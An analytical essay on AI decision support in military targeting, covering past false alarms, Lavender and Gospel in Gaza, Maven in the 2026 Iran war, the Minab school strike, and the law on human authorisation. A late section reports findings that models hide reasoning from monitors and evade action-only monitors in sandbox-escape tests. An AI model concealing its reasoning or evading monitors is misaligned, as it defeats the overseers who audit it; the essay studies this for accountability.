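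A second US ship, the *Sides*, had the same aircraft on radar and judged it non-hostile seconds before *Vincennes* fired. The cruiser's own data supported the same, correct conclusion, but the captain did not change his mind in time. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed, and that the crew were under severe stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that another officer had passed information to the captain without adequately verifying it.

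The computer may have contributed by reassigning a track number. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a secondary account, explains that Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then gave it a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. If the account is right, the reading was accurate but described a different aircraft from the one he was asking about. The same error could happen in a shared targeting database.

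Later systems have not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, and the crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the shooting entirely avoidable and blamed a pattern of miscommunication and oversights. The captain had little awareness of the situation, and rushed training and failed equipment contributed.

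### What separated the false alarms from the shootings

| Incident | Source of the false belief | Time available | Independent evidence at hand | Who could authorise what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | About 8 minutes until NORAD was confident | Satellites and radars showing no launches | Officers could take precautions, but not order retaliation |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip in message equipment | Minutes | Sensor data that bypassed the faulty equipment | As in 1979 |
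| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria and no IFF reply | About 1 minute | Very little | Crew could fire in self-defence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False track or misclassified jet | Probably very little | A second battery with the same type of radar | Automatic firing once a launcher was ready |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew's misreading of correct data | Minutes | The ship's own data and the *Sides* | Captain ordered the launch |

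NORAD's officers had both more time and better evidence than the Patriot crews, so comparing them can't show whether time or evidence helped more. The *Vincennes* crew had correct data and minutes to decide but still made the wrong decision, which suggests that evidence does little to help people who are already in a fight and expect an attack.

The officers in 1979 and 1980 could also take reversible steps while they checked, such as starting engines or launching unarmed command aircraft. The Patriot crews and the captain of *Vincennes* had to either fire or risk being hit. A targeting staff could also take a middle course by sending a drone for another look, provided the enemy doesn't mistake the precaution for an attack. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards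 were as good.

### Errors that nobody investigated

These incidents can't show how often people catch a machine's errors, because inquiries usually follow a death or a public scandal. The warning system's officers assessed 147 possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and almost all of them attracted no attention. Before June 1980 NORAD didn't record when its computers or communications equipment produced false data, though its spokesmen estimated that this happened two or three times a year. The correct judgement aboard the *Sides* would probably have gone unnoticed too if the *Vincennes* had held its fire.

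The published record leaves out errors that reviewers caught, and it may also leave out some of the worst errors because nobody discovered them. An air force knows when one of its aircraft fails to return, and nobody can hide the loss of an airliner. But if an army destroys a bakery that its software labelled a command post, it may record the strike as a success and never open an inquiry.

The older systems were also easier to investigate than agents built on language models. Patriot's classification rules were fixed, so the British board could identify criteria that were too broad and recommend narrower ones. NORAD could recreate the conditions of 3 June and see the false missiles again, though the suspected chip did not fail in later tests. An agent may give different answers to the same question, and its memory may have changed since the error. Investigators would need a copy of its memory,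 its inputs and the exact version of the model from the time of the error. With no explicit rule to inspect, they might also need to rerun the agent many times to find the cause.

None of these systems raised its confidence in its own conclusions by rereading them over hours or days, as an agent with a memory could. The inquiries therefore show directly how people respond to false data and how automatic procedures carry an error forward, but they provide only indirect evidence about this feedback loop. The random twos in the missile counts of June 1980 were also easier to spot than an agent's mistake might be, because an agent could write a plausible explanation for its count.

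## What recent wars show

Israel has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza since at least 2021, and US forces have used Maven in the war with Iran since it began in February 2026. Neither government has published a full account of how its software performed. Officials describe the systems in general terms and often praise them. Most of the detailed criticism comes from serving and former personnel who spoke to journalists anonymously, and outsiders cannot check how much these sources saw.

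### Gaza: lists of buildings and lists of people

The Israeli military said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets, passes its recommendations to an analyst. The stated goal is a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Such a match would be reassuring if analysts reached their conclusions separately, but if they saw the recommendation first, it could also mean that they had stopped disagreeing with it.

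Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet later that year that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. It is unclear whether reviewers rejected the other half or the air force didn't get to them.

Lavender, a second system, marks people instead of buildings, and nearly everything known about it comes from anonymous sources. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the software had learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, such as frequent changes of phone or address. It then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its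 peak it marked about 37,000 people, though the number depended on where the military set the cut-off score.

According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that 90% belonged to people linked to Hamas, and the military then let officers use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

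The true number of misidentified people could be higher. Lowering the cut-off brings in weaker cases, so accuracy measured at one cut-off is a poor guide to accuracy at another. The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source complained that the training data had treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and a checker who used the same loose definition would have counted those identifications as correct.

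Abraham's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men. This check used evidence from outside the score, but it could catch a mistake only if the target was not a man, so a male civil defence worker would pass it.

Names from the list also went into tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy? that alerted officers when a marked man appeared to have entered his family home. One source described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. Phones often changed hands during the war, which could cause errors in both systems at once. If Lavender marked a man partly because his phone had once belonged to a militant, tracking that phone would lead to his house. An officer could then take the alert as confirmation,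 even though the label and the location both depended on the same mistaken link between the phone and the militant.

If the officers' account is right, a machine's inference about a person led to automatic tracking and then to a strike that a human approved with little checking. Abraham doesn't report that Lavender used the strikes as new evidence, so his account doesn't describe a feedback loop. But his sources said that, to save time, the military had stopped checking who had died in attacks on low-ranking targets. Without those checks, a strike on the wrong man would not have led anyone to correct the list or question the method that produced it.

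The Israeli military denied much of this in an official response. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This directly contradicts the officers' account of what the software did, but it conflicts less with their account of the reviews, since officers can spend 20 seconds on a target even when the rules require an independent examination. Six people, however well placed, can't establish how most officers behaved, and the military has not released records that would show this.

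### Maven, Claude and Grok in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Using Maven, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that forces in Iran used Maven to combine intelligence, match targets with units and draft courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

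Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven did. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude together suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives Claude the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents. Even that role could matter, because an officer who can reorder a ranking she disagrees with won't know what a summary left out if she hasn't read the document.

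The official position is that people stayed in charge. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper's statement, like the Pentagon's assurance about Agent Network, concerns the last step.

The government ended its contracts with Anthropic at the end of February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials acknowledged in March that forces were still using Claude in Iran. By June the Pentagon was also using xAI's model Grok in Maven.

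### Where "5,000 targets in 96 hours" came from

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the international law specialists Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US operations in the campaign engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours, that Grok generated 2,000 of them, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. Similar numbers appear in earlier sources, but with different meanings.

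The figure of 2,000 comes from Stanley's sworn statement in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that the military needed its AI. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes the statement, in which Stanley said that Maven had enabled US forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He separately praised the efficiency that the government's version of Grok had made possible.

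Later accounts credited Grok instead of Maven. According to press coverage collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*, the Justice Department's motion said that Grok had enabled the strikes. Woodcock and Dorsey's article says that Grok generated the targets.

That last version is hard to believe. Israel National News reported that Cooper said, less than 100 hours into the war, that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in all. Grok would have had to generate nearly all of them, including sites that analysts had listed years earlier. After the opening weeks of the war, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date" and that it was unclear which rival's model, if any, would become available there. Stanley's statement is good evidence that Maven was using Grok by June but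 weak evidence of what Grok did in the first four days, and the government submitted it to persuade a court that xAI was valuable.

Central Command reported striking 5,000 targets over ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days. The claim of 5,000 targets in 96 hours probably comes from a count of munitions, since the number and period match, though nobody has confirmed this. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) estimates that the United States, Israel and their allies used 5,197 munitions in that time. That total includes interceptors fired at incoming missiles, 943 of them Patriot rounds.

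The goal of 1,000 an hour predates the war and appears in CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study of how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven in exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study's description of the goal as helping a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", but the article's headline refers to targets instead. A tactical decision might be to send a drone for another look or to leave a building alone, so a commander could make 1,000 decisions and strike far fewer targets.

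### How many reviewers would be enough

By the official count, US forces struck about 21 targets an hour over the first four days, and about 42 an hour on the first day. If they had struck 5,000 targets in those 96 hours, the rate would have been about 52 an hour. The difference matters for judging whether people had time to check the targets.

Checking 1,000 decisions an hour, at ten minutes each, would occupy about 167 reviewers at once, or about 500 people working in three shifts. The XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting cell had about 20 people. Even if all 20 did nothing but review, each reviewer would have about 72 seconds per decision.

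| Pace | Reviewers needed at ten minutes each | Time per target if 20 people review |
|---|---|---|
| 21 an hour (average of first four days) | 4 | 58 minutes |
| 42 an hour (first day) | 7 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (goal for decisions) | 167 | 72 seconds |

At the pace US forces reached, a handful of people could have given every struck target a ten-minute check. The true workload was higher, because the official figures count only the targets that forces struck. If reviewers rejected half the targets they saw, they had to check twice as many as the figures show. Strikes also come in waves, so the busiest hour may have been much busier than the average. Even so, the campaign's overall pace was slow enough to allow a short check of every target.

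A short check may not be enough, however. In ten minutes an officer can read a file and look at a picture, but she can't find out what a building has been used for since someone last reviewed its record. If that took an analyst a full day per target, twenty analysts would need 50 working days to check the first day's 1,000 targets. They could do it before a war, when most fixed sites are already on a list, but not in the hours before an attack.

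Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence on a target is "exceedingly small". Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports similar warnings at a hearing in Washington in September. Neither gives a review time for Iran, and no official has published one.

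The pressure may also change as a war continues. According to Axios's anonymous sources, cited by O'Connor, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon by July that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets. A commander who still wants to strike then needs new targets, which analysts have had less time to study. The Israeli officer who added 1,200 names when attacks slowed described much the same incentive.

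### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said this happened at 10.45, an hour after the attacks began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later found that two cruise missiles had hit the school in a US air strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

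Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and the UN mission gives 157, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Since 168 appears elsewhere as the total number of deaths, this higher count may come from mistaking that total for the number of children.

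The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found in a visual investigation that a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, in an analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation reported by Air Force Times.

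People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that US records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to EconoTimes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the target database. In a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey describe, a former DIA analyst said analysts were supposed to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. He said many records had gone years without review, analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors, and the leadership considered the upkeep acceptable.

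If that rule covered the Minab site, someone should have reviewed its record by 2021, five years after the fence was up. But the analyst also said that only a small fraction of the possible targets in Iran had ever been fully developed, so the site may have been listed without a deadline for review.

The military later had several chances to correct the record. According to The New Arab, an anonymous source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but its findings never reached the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Three of CNN's sources said that the target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it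 again.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then included the site among its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts.

Public sources don't identify who approved the strike. Albergotti describes the usual procedure from interviews with former military leaders. The base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners chose in advance, and military lawyers would have examined the list. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October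 that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not present this as inside knowledge.

The Pentagon has still not released its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July. In October a congressman, Jason Crow, asked for a release date, while anonymous sources told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings remained unpublished. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding doesn't explain how the target passed through Maven.

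### Old data or fast software?

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say failed to notice the new walls in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing images or even searching the internet could have revealed the school.

CNN's account gives this some support, since it reports that a surveillance tool detected the changes. But the school remained on the target list because nobody transferred the finding to the database, so better detection alone would not have saved it. Albergotti's article is also better evidence of normal practice than of what happened in this case. It appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and its account of how the base got onto the list relies on what former officials thought was likely.

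Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the bad intelligence. They argue that it very quickly turned an old record into an operational decision and left people fewer opportunities to question it. They want the targeting process to keep some friction, meaning time and room for doubt. They add that a single polished interface makes it hard for an officer to see where the data came from or how good they are.

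Bloomberg's sources support the part about excessive confidence in Maven. CNN's sources complicate the part about hidden data, because they describe alerts that people saw and overrode. If CNN's sources are right, the officers had a warning about provenance, and a clearer display would have made little difference. They needed a rule that no one could send an out-of-date target forward until an analyst had checked it.

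Speed may also have affected when the Minab base was struck. By CSIS's comparison, a force without Maven could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. If the base had been among the 100 most important, the same record would probably have led to the same strike. If it had been lower on the list, the attack would have come later, when parents might have been keeping their children at home and an analyst might have had time to look again. Nobody has published the base's priority, so we can't tell which would have happened.

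The evidence of neglect is stronger than the evidence that the software contributed. Satellite images show the fence was there by 2016, and a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated data, according to officials who briefed The New York Times. Maven may plausibly have made the mistake worse, but the evidence for this is mainly anonymous accounts of an unpublished review. Human error doesn't rule out a role for the software, since the same people chose to use it at that speed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to meet the legal duty to take all feasible precautions, which applies whatever software a force uses.

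Minab shows how an unverified record can pass quickly through a modern targeting system and several human reviews. People entered a label that had once been correct for the building but became false when the building changed. The case is not an example of a system raising its confidence by reusing its own conclusions as evidence. No public account suggests that Maven produced the label or counted it several times.

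Designers could have the software give each label less weight as it ages, which would have helped at Minab. This would do little against an agent that rewrites its inferred label every few hours, because each new version would have a recent date. To handle that case, the software would have to record when a person or sensor last observed the building, and keep that date unchanged when an agent repeats the label.

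More automation might also prevent some errors of this kind. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. This would add information from outside the military's own records, which the Minab file lacked. It would work only if somebody had to resolve the mismatch before a strike, since Minab's reviewers had reportedly already received warnings.

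### What secrecy hides

No public error rate for either war is based on what investigators found after the strikes. Lavender's reported 10% error rate came from a check of names, not of people killed. There is no comparable figure for Iran. One school was confirmed hit among more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has published an inspection of the other targets, so this doesn't imply an error rate of 0.1%.

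An inspection would have to choose struck sites at random and use evidence that did not come from the original target file. An inspector who relied on that file might find the building listed as a "Revolutionary Guard facility" and record a successful strike. An existing US military review could supply some of the independent evidence. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the mission. Anonymous sources cited by Egypt Independent said that nobody had ordered this review for Minab and that it had not begun by early July. Investigators in a separate inquiry had interviewed some of the service members involved.

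Rejected recommendations are also secret, apart from Kochavi's remark that Israel attacked half of its machine-made targets in 2021. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret without the reasons for each rejection. If officers approve 500 of 1,000 proposals, they may be reviewing poor software carefully, or they may have approved everything until no aircraft were left. If they approve 990, the software may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped reading the proposals. Distinguishing these explanations would require both a record of why officers refused targets and later checks on some of the targets they approved.

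It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the software. Staff working by hand might have used the same outdated record and struck the same school. They might also have made more mistakes per target but killed fewer civilians, because they would have attacked far fewer places.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, and that a force that doesn't check can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

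## What law and military policy require of human authorisation

The duty Human Rights Watch invoked over the Minab school applies to the people who plan and approve attacks, whatever software they use. Governments have also written rules for military AI, but most cover only weapons that can attack on their own.

### Verifying a target under Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and anyone who learns that a target is not military must cancel or suspend the attack.

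The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty. But the ICRC treats precautions in attack as customary law, which binds all states, and the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

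Article 57 doesn't specify how many sources an officer needs or what kind. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew under fire therefore has to do less checking than a staff that prepares a target list months ahead.

A system's inference can be part of the evidence. Human analysts also identify many command posts by inference, since they rarely see a commander inside. If a second program reached the same conclusion from different evidence, such as captured documents instead of radio bursts, that would add support. But the first system's own label adds none when it comes back through a shared database, so an officer who counts it as confirmation has not verified the claim.

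The ICRC takes a similar view, based on the duty to assess information from all available sources. It considers that relying solely on one system's output to judge whether something is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

The law is less clear when the officer can't tell that two entries share an origin. If the display marks them as copies, she can read the mark in seconds, and ignoring it would be hard to defend. But if the software has discarded the record of where they came from, she may be unable to trace them in the time she has. If her duty is judged only at the moment of approval, worse records would therefore make it lighter.

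Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an armed force can't use AI to shorten the time for checking and then cite the lack of time as its excuse. By the same reasoning, a force that chose software without provenance records couldn't use their absence as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and courts have yet to settle the point.

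Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it also applies to earlier steps than the Pentagon's assurances, which concern final decisions. A staff officer who puts a building on a target list has a duty to verify it. If an agent adds the building instead, no person has done that part of the planning, and the officer who approves the strike has to do all the verifying.

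### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

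The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In 2018 US officials called the term flexible and said its meaning could differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon.

Specialists disagree about which systems the directive covers. Annett and Giordano write that it "mandates human involvement" in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that it does not cover decision support. The directive's text supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

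| System | Does the directive apply? | Must senior officials approve it before development and again before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Usually |
| Supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
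| Cyber capability | No | No |
| Software that only recommends targets | No | No |

Annett and Giordano's description is too strong even for the weapons that the directive covers. The directive permits weapons that attack without further human intervention if they pass the review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version never required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't require one either.

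The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Legislation reproduced by ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. Software that only recommends targets never needs a waiver, so Congress would not learn about it from these notices.

The boundary is less clear once the software connects to a gun. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked them. The directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement, but doesn't specify how much the operator must know about the target. Suppose Maven nominates a building, an officer approves it within seconds, and Maven sends the fire order to an artillery unit. The arrangement is semi-autonomous at most if approving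 counts as selecting; otherwise, the software and the gun together look like an autonomous weapon that has never had a senior review.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The software would then be subject to the requirement that covered weapons use data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A summary that omits the word "probable" without flagging the omission would have trouble meeting that standard.

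Other US policies cover decision support, but only in general terms. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive reprints, apply to all the department's AI and call for auditable data sources and a way to switch systems off. NSPM-11 requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct it. Under a strict reading, a force would have to find out what its strikes had hit. But the memorandum contains no rule on who must approve a target, and its passage on commanders' accountability concerns privacy and civil liberties.

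### A commander's approval as the safeguard

The Pentagon holds that a commander's approval is enough. It relies on this position in its assurances that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that humans made the final decisions in Iran. NSPM-11 describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission, and presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

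This position has a good case. Armed forces already have a system for making one person answerable for a strike, backed by lawyers, courts martial and rules of engagement. Separate rules for software might make it less clear who is responsible, or delay a tool that would have prevented mistakes.

The position works less well when the approval rests on a false inference. Suppose the command post turns out to be a taxi firm's dispatch office. The commander is responsible in the sense that she ordered the strike, but the law judges her by the information reasonably available when she decided. If every item in the file agreed and nothing showed that they were copies, she probably acted reasonably. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, and under the statute of the International Criminal Court an honest mistake about the facts can rule these out. The state would owe compensation if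 its forces had broken the law, but a reasonable mistake may not be a violation.

Something similar happened in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the site, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check it listed the embassy at its old address. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded in 2000 that the aircrew were not responsible for having the wrong target. It also concluded that charging senior leaders would be inappropriate, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

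In that case investigators could trace the error to people who had chosen a poor method of locating the building. With an agent, the equivalent step might be a summary that the agent wrote and nobody read. The commander would still have approved the strike, but perhaps no one would have decided that the building was a command post.

### Approval with an independent check and enough time

The ICRC accepts that commanders may use these systems and that the systems may help them consider more information, but it is concerned that approval can become a "rubber stamp". It recommends giving users time to deliberate and designing the software so that they can challenge the output and cross-check it against another source. It also notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down before an attack, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

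Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. These would include limits that keep the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle. If "basis for targeting decisions" included programs that only raise doubts about a target, the moratorium could also remove useful software, such as a program that detects a new fence around a school.

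Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose keeping the systems in use and extending Directive 3000.09 to cover them. They want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, and operators to review each such target carefully at every stage of targeting. They also recommend mandatory legal reviews of the software as a "means or method of warfare", the category under which states already review new weapons before adopting them.

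The reviews would be feasible at the pace of the Iran campaign. With four stages and ten minutes per review, the first day's 1,000 targets would have required about 28 reviewers on duty around the clock. At 1,000 targets an hour, the same rule would require about 667, so in practice it would also limit the pace of targeting.

Requiring a check makes it easier to assign responsibility for a false inference. An investigator could ask who was supposed to compare the label with another source, and whether they did. If a commander had left her staff too little time for the check, she would bear at least part of the blame under Human Rights Watch's argument. Naming someone to do the check without giving them time or evidence would achieve much less, since it would mainly determine in advance who took the blame.

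Extra reviews don't guarantee an independent check, since four officers who read the same display could all approve the taxi office. The ICRC's requirement of another source is a better safeguard, if that source has not copied the label. But sometimes a second source will support the mistake by coincidence, and a careful officer will approve a wrong target without anyone being at fault.

### Authorisation in advance

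When a missile is seconds from a ship, nobody has time to consult another source. People can instead exercise judgement earlier, by deciding what a defensive weapon may attack, where and for how long. Directive 3000.09 allows for this. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment, not people.

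The directive still requires designers to show that such a weapon will finish its attack within a period and area that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but a type of tank is too general to count as a selected target. A commander who authorised attacks on every launcher of a certain model would therefore be using an autonomous weapon, even if she had approved the model herself.

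Here the commander who set the limits is accountable for errors those limits made foreseeable, as are the officials who approved the system. The British inquiry into the Tornado shows that this kind of accountability can work, because the board could examine criteria written down beforehand.

Authorising attacks in advance works much less well when the authorisation depends on an inference. Radar can measure an approaching missile's speed and course, but no sensor can measure whether a building is a command post. Suppose a commander authorised attacks on any site that the software rated at least 80% likely to hold a launcher. Counting a single report three times, which raises the estimate from 31% to 88%, would then lead to an attack without anyone looking at the evidence. The commander would be accountable for choosing a reckless rule, but nobody would have had a chance to catch the error.

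Advance authorisation suits decision support better when the action is easy to reverse. A commander could let the software send an unarmed drone for another look at any doubtful site away from a border, since a mistake would usually waste only a flight. If she wanted to authorise attacks in advance, she could require two observations from different kinds of sensor instead of a probability the software had calculated.

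### Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as a record

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose that the Pentagon preserve the reasoning that models write out before they answer. An auditor could then read why an agent concluded that the building was a command post. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could make faithful, readable reasoning a condition for buying such systems.

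Recent findings make this safeguard look weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An agent might therefore write only "trucks and radio activity, probable command post" after using a dozen other records, including its own earlier label. An auditor would find a short, sensible explanation that omitted the circular step.

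Despite the institute's findings, investigators can still use a model's written reasoning to find errors that appear in it. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions, and the institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. But a clean explanation doesn't prove that the inference was sound.

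A record of the model's inputs would be a more dependable way to detect circular inference than the model's own account. The software around a model has to retrieve each note or report before the model can read it, so it can log what it retrieved. The log would show that the six o'clock summary drew on the two o'clock guess. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for logging as well as reasoning, and the logging doesn't depend on how much a model writes down.

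An input log records the model's inputs but not which of them influenced its answer. Investigators could test whether the earlier label did by removing it, running the model again several times and comparing the answers. This is practical after a strike, or for a sample of targets beforehand, but probably not for every target on a busy day.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't legally binding. It covers only that decision and not the software that assesses a warning or recommends a response, although the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in the warning system.

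The Biden administration had a broader rule for its own forces. The framework that accompanied its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would include some decision support. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which may contain a similar rule.

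*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill in June would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Under the draft, a president could still rely on a model's assessment that an attack was under way and choose among strike options that a model had drawn up.

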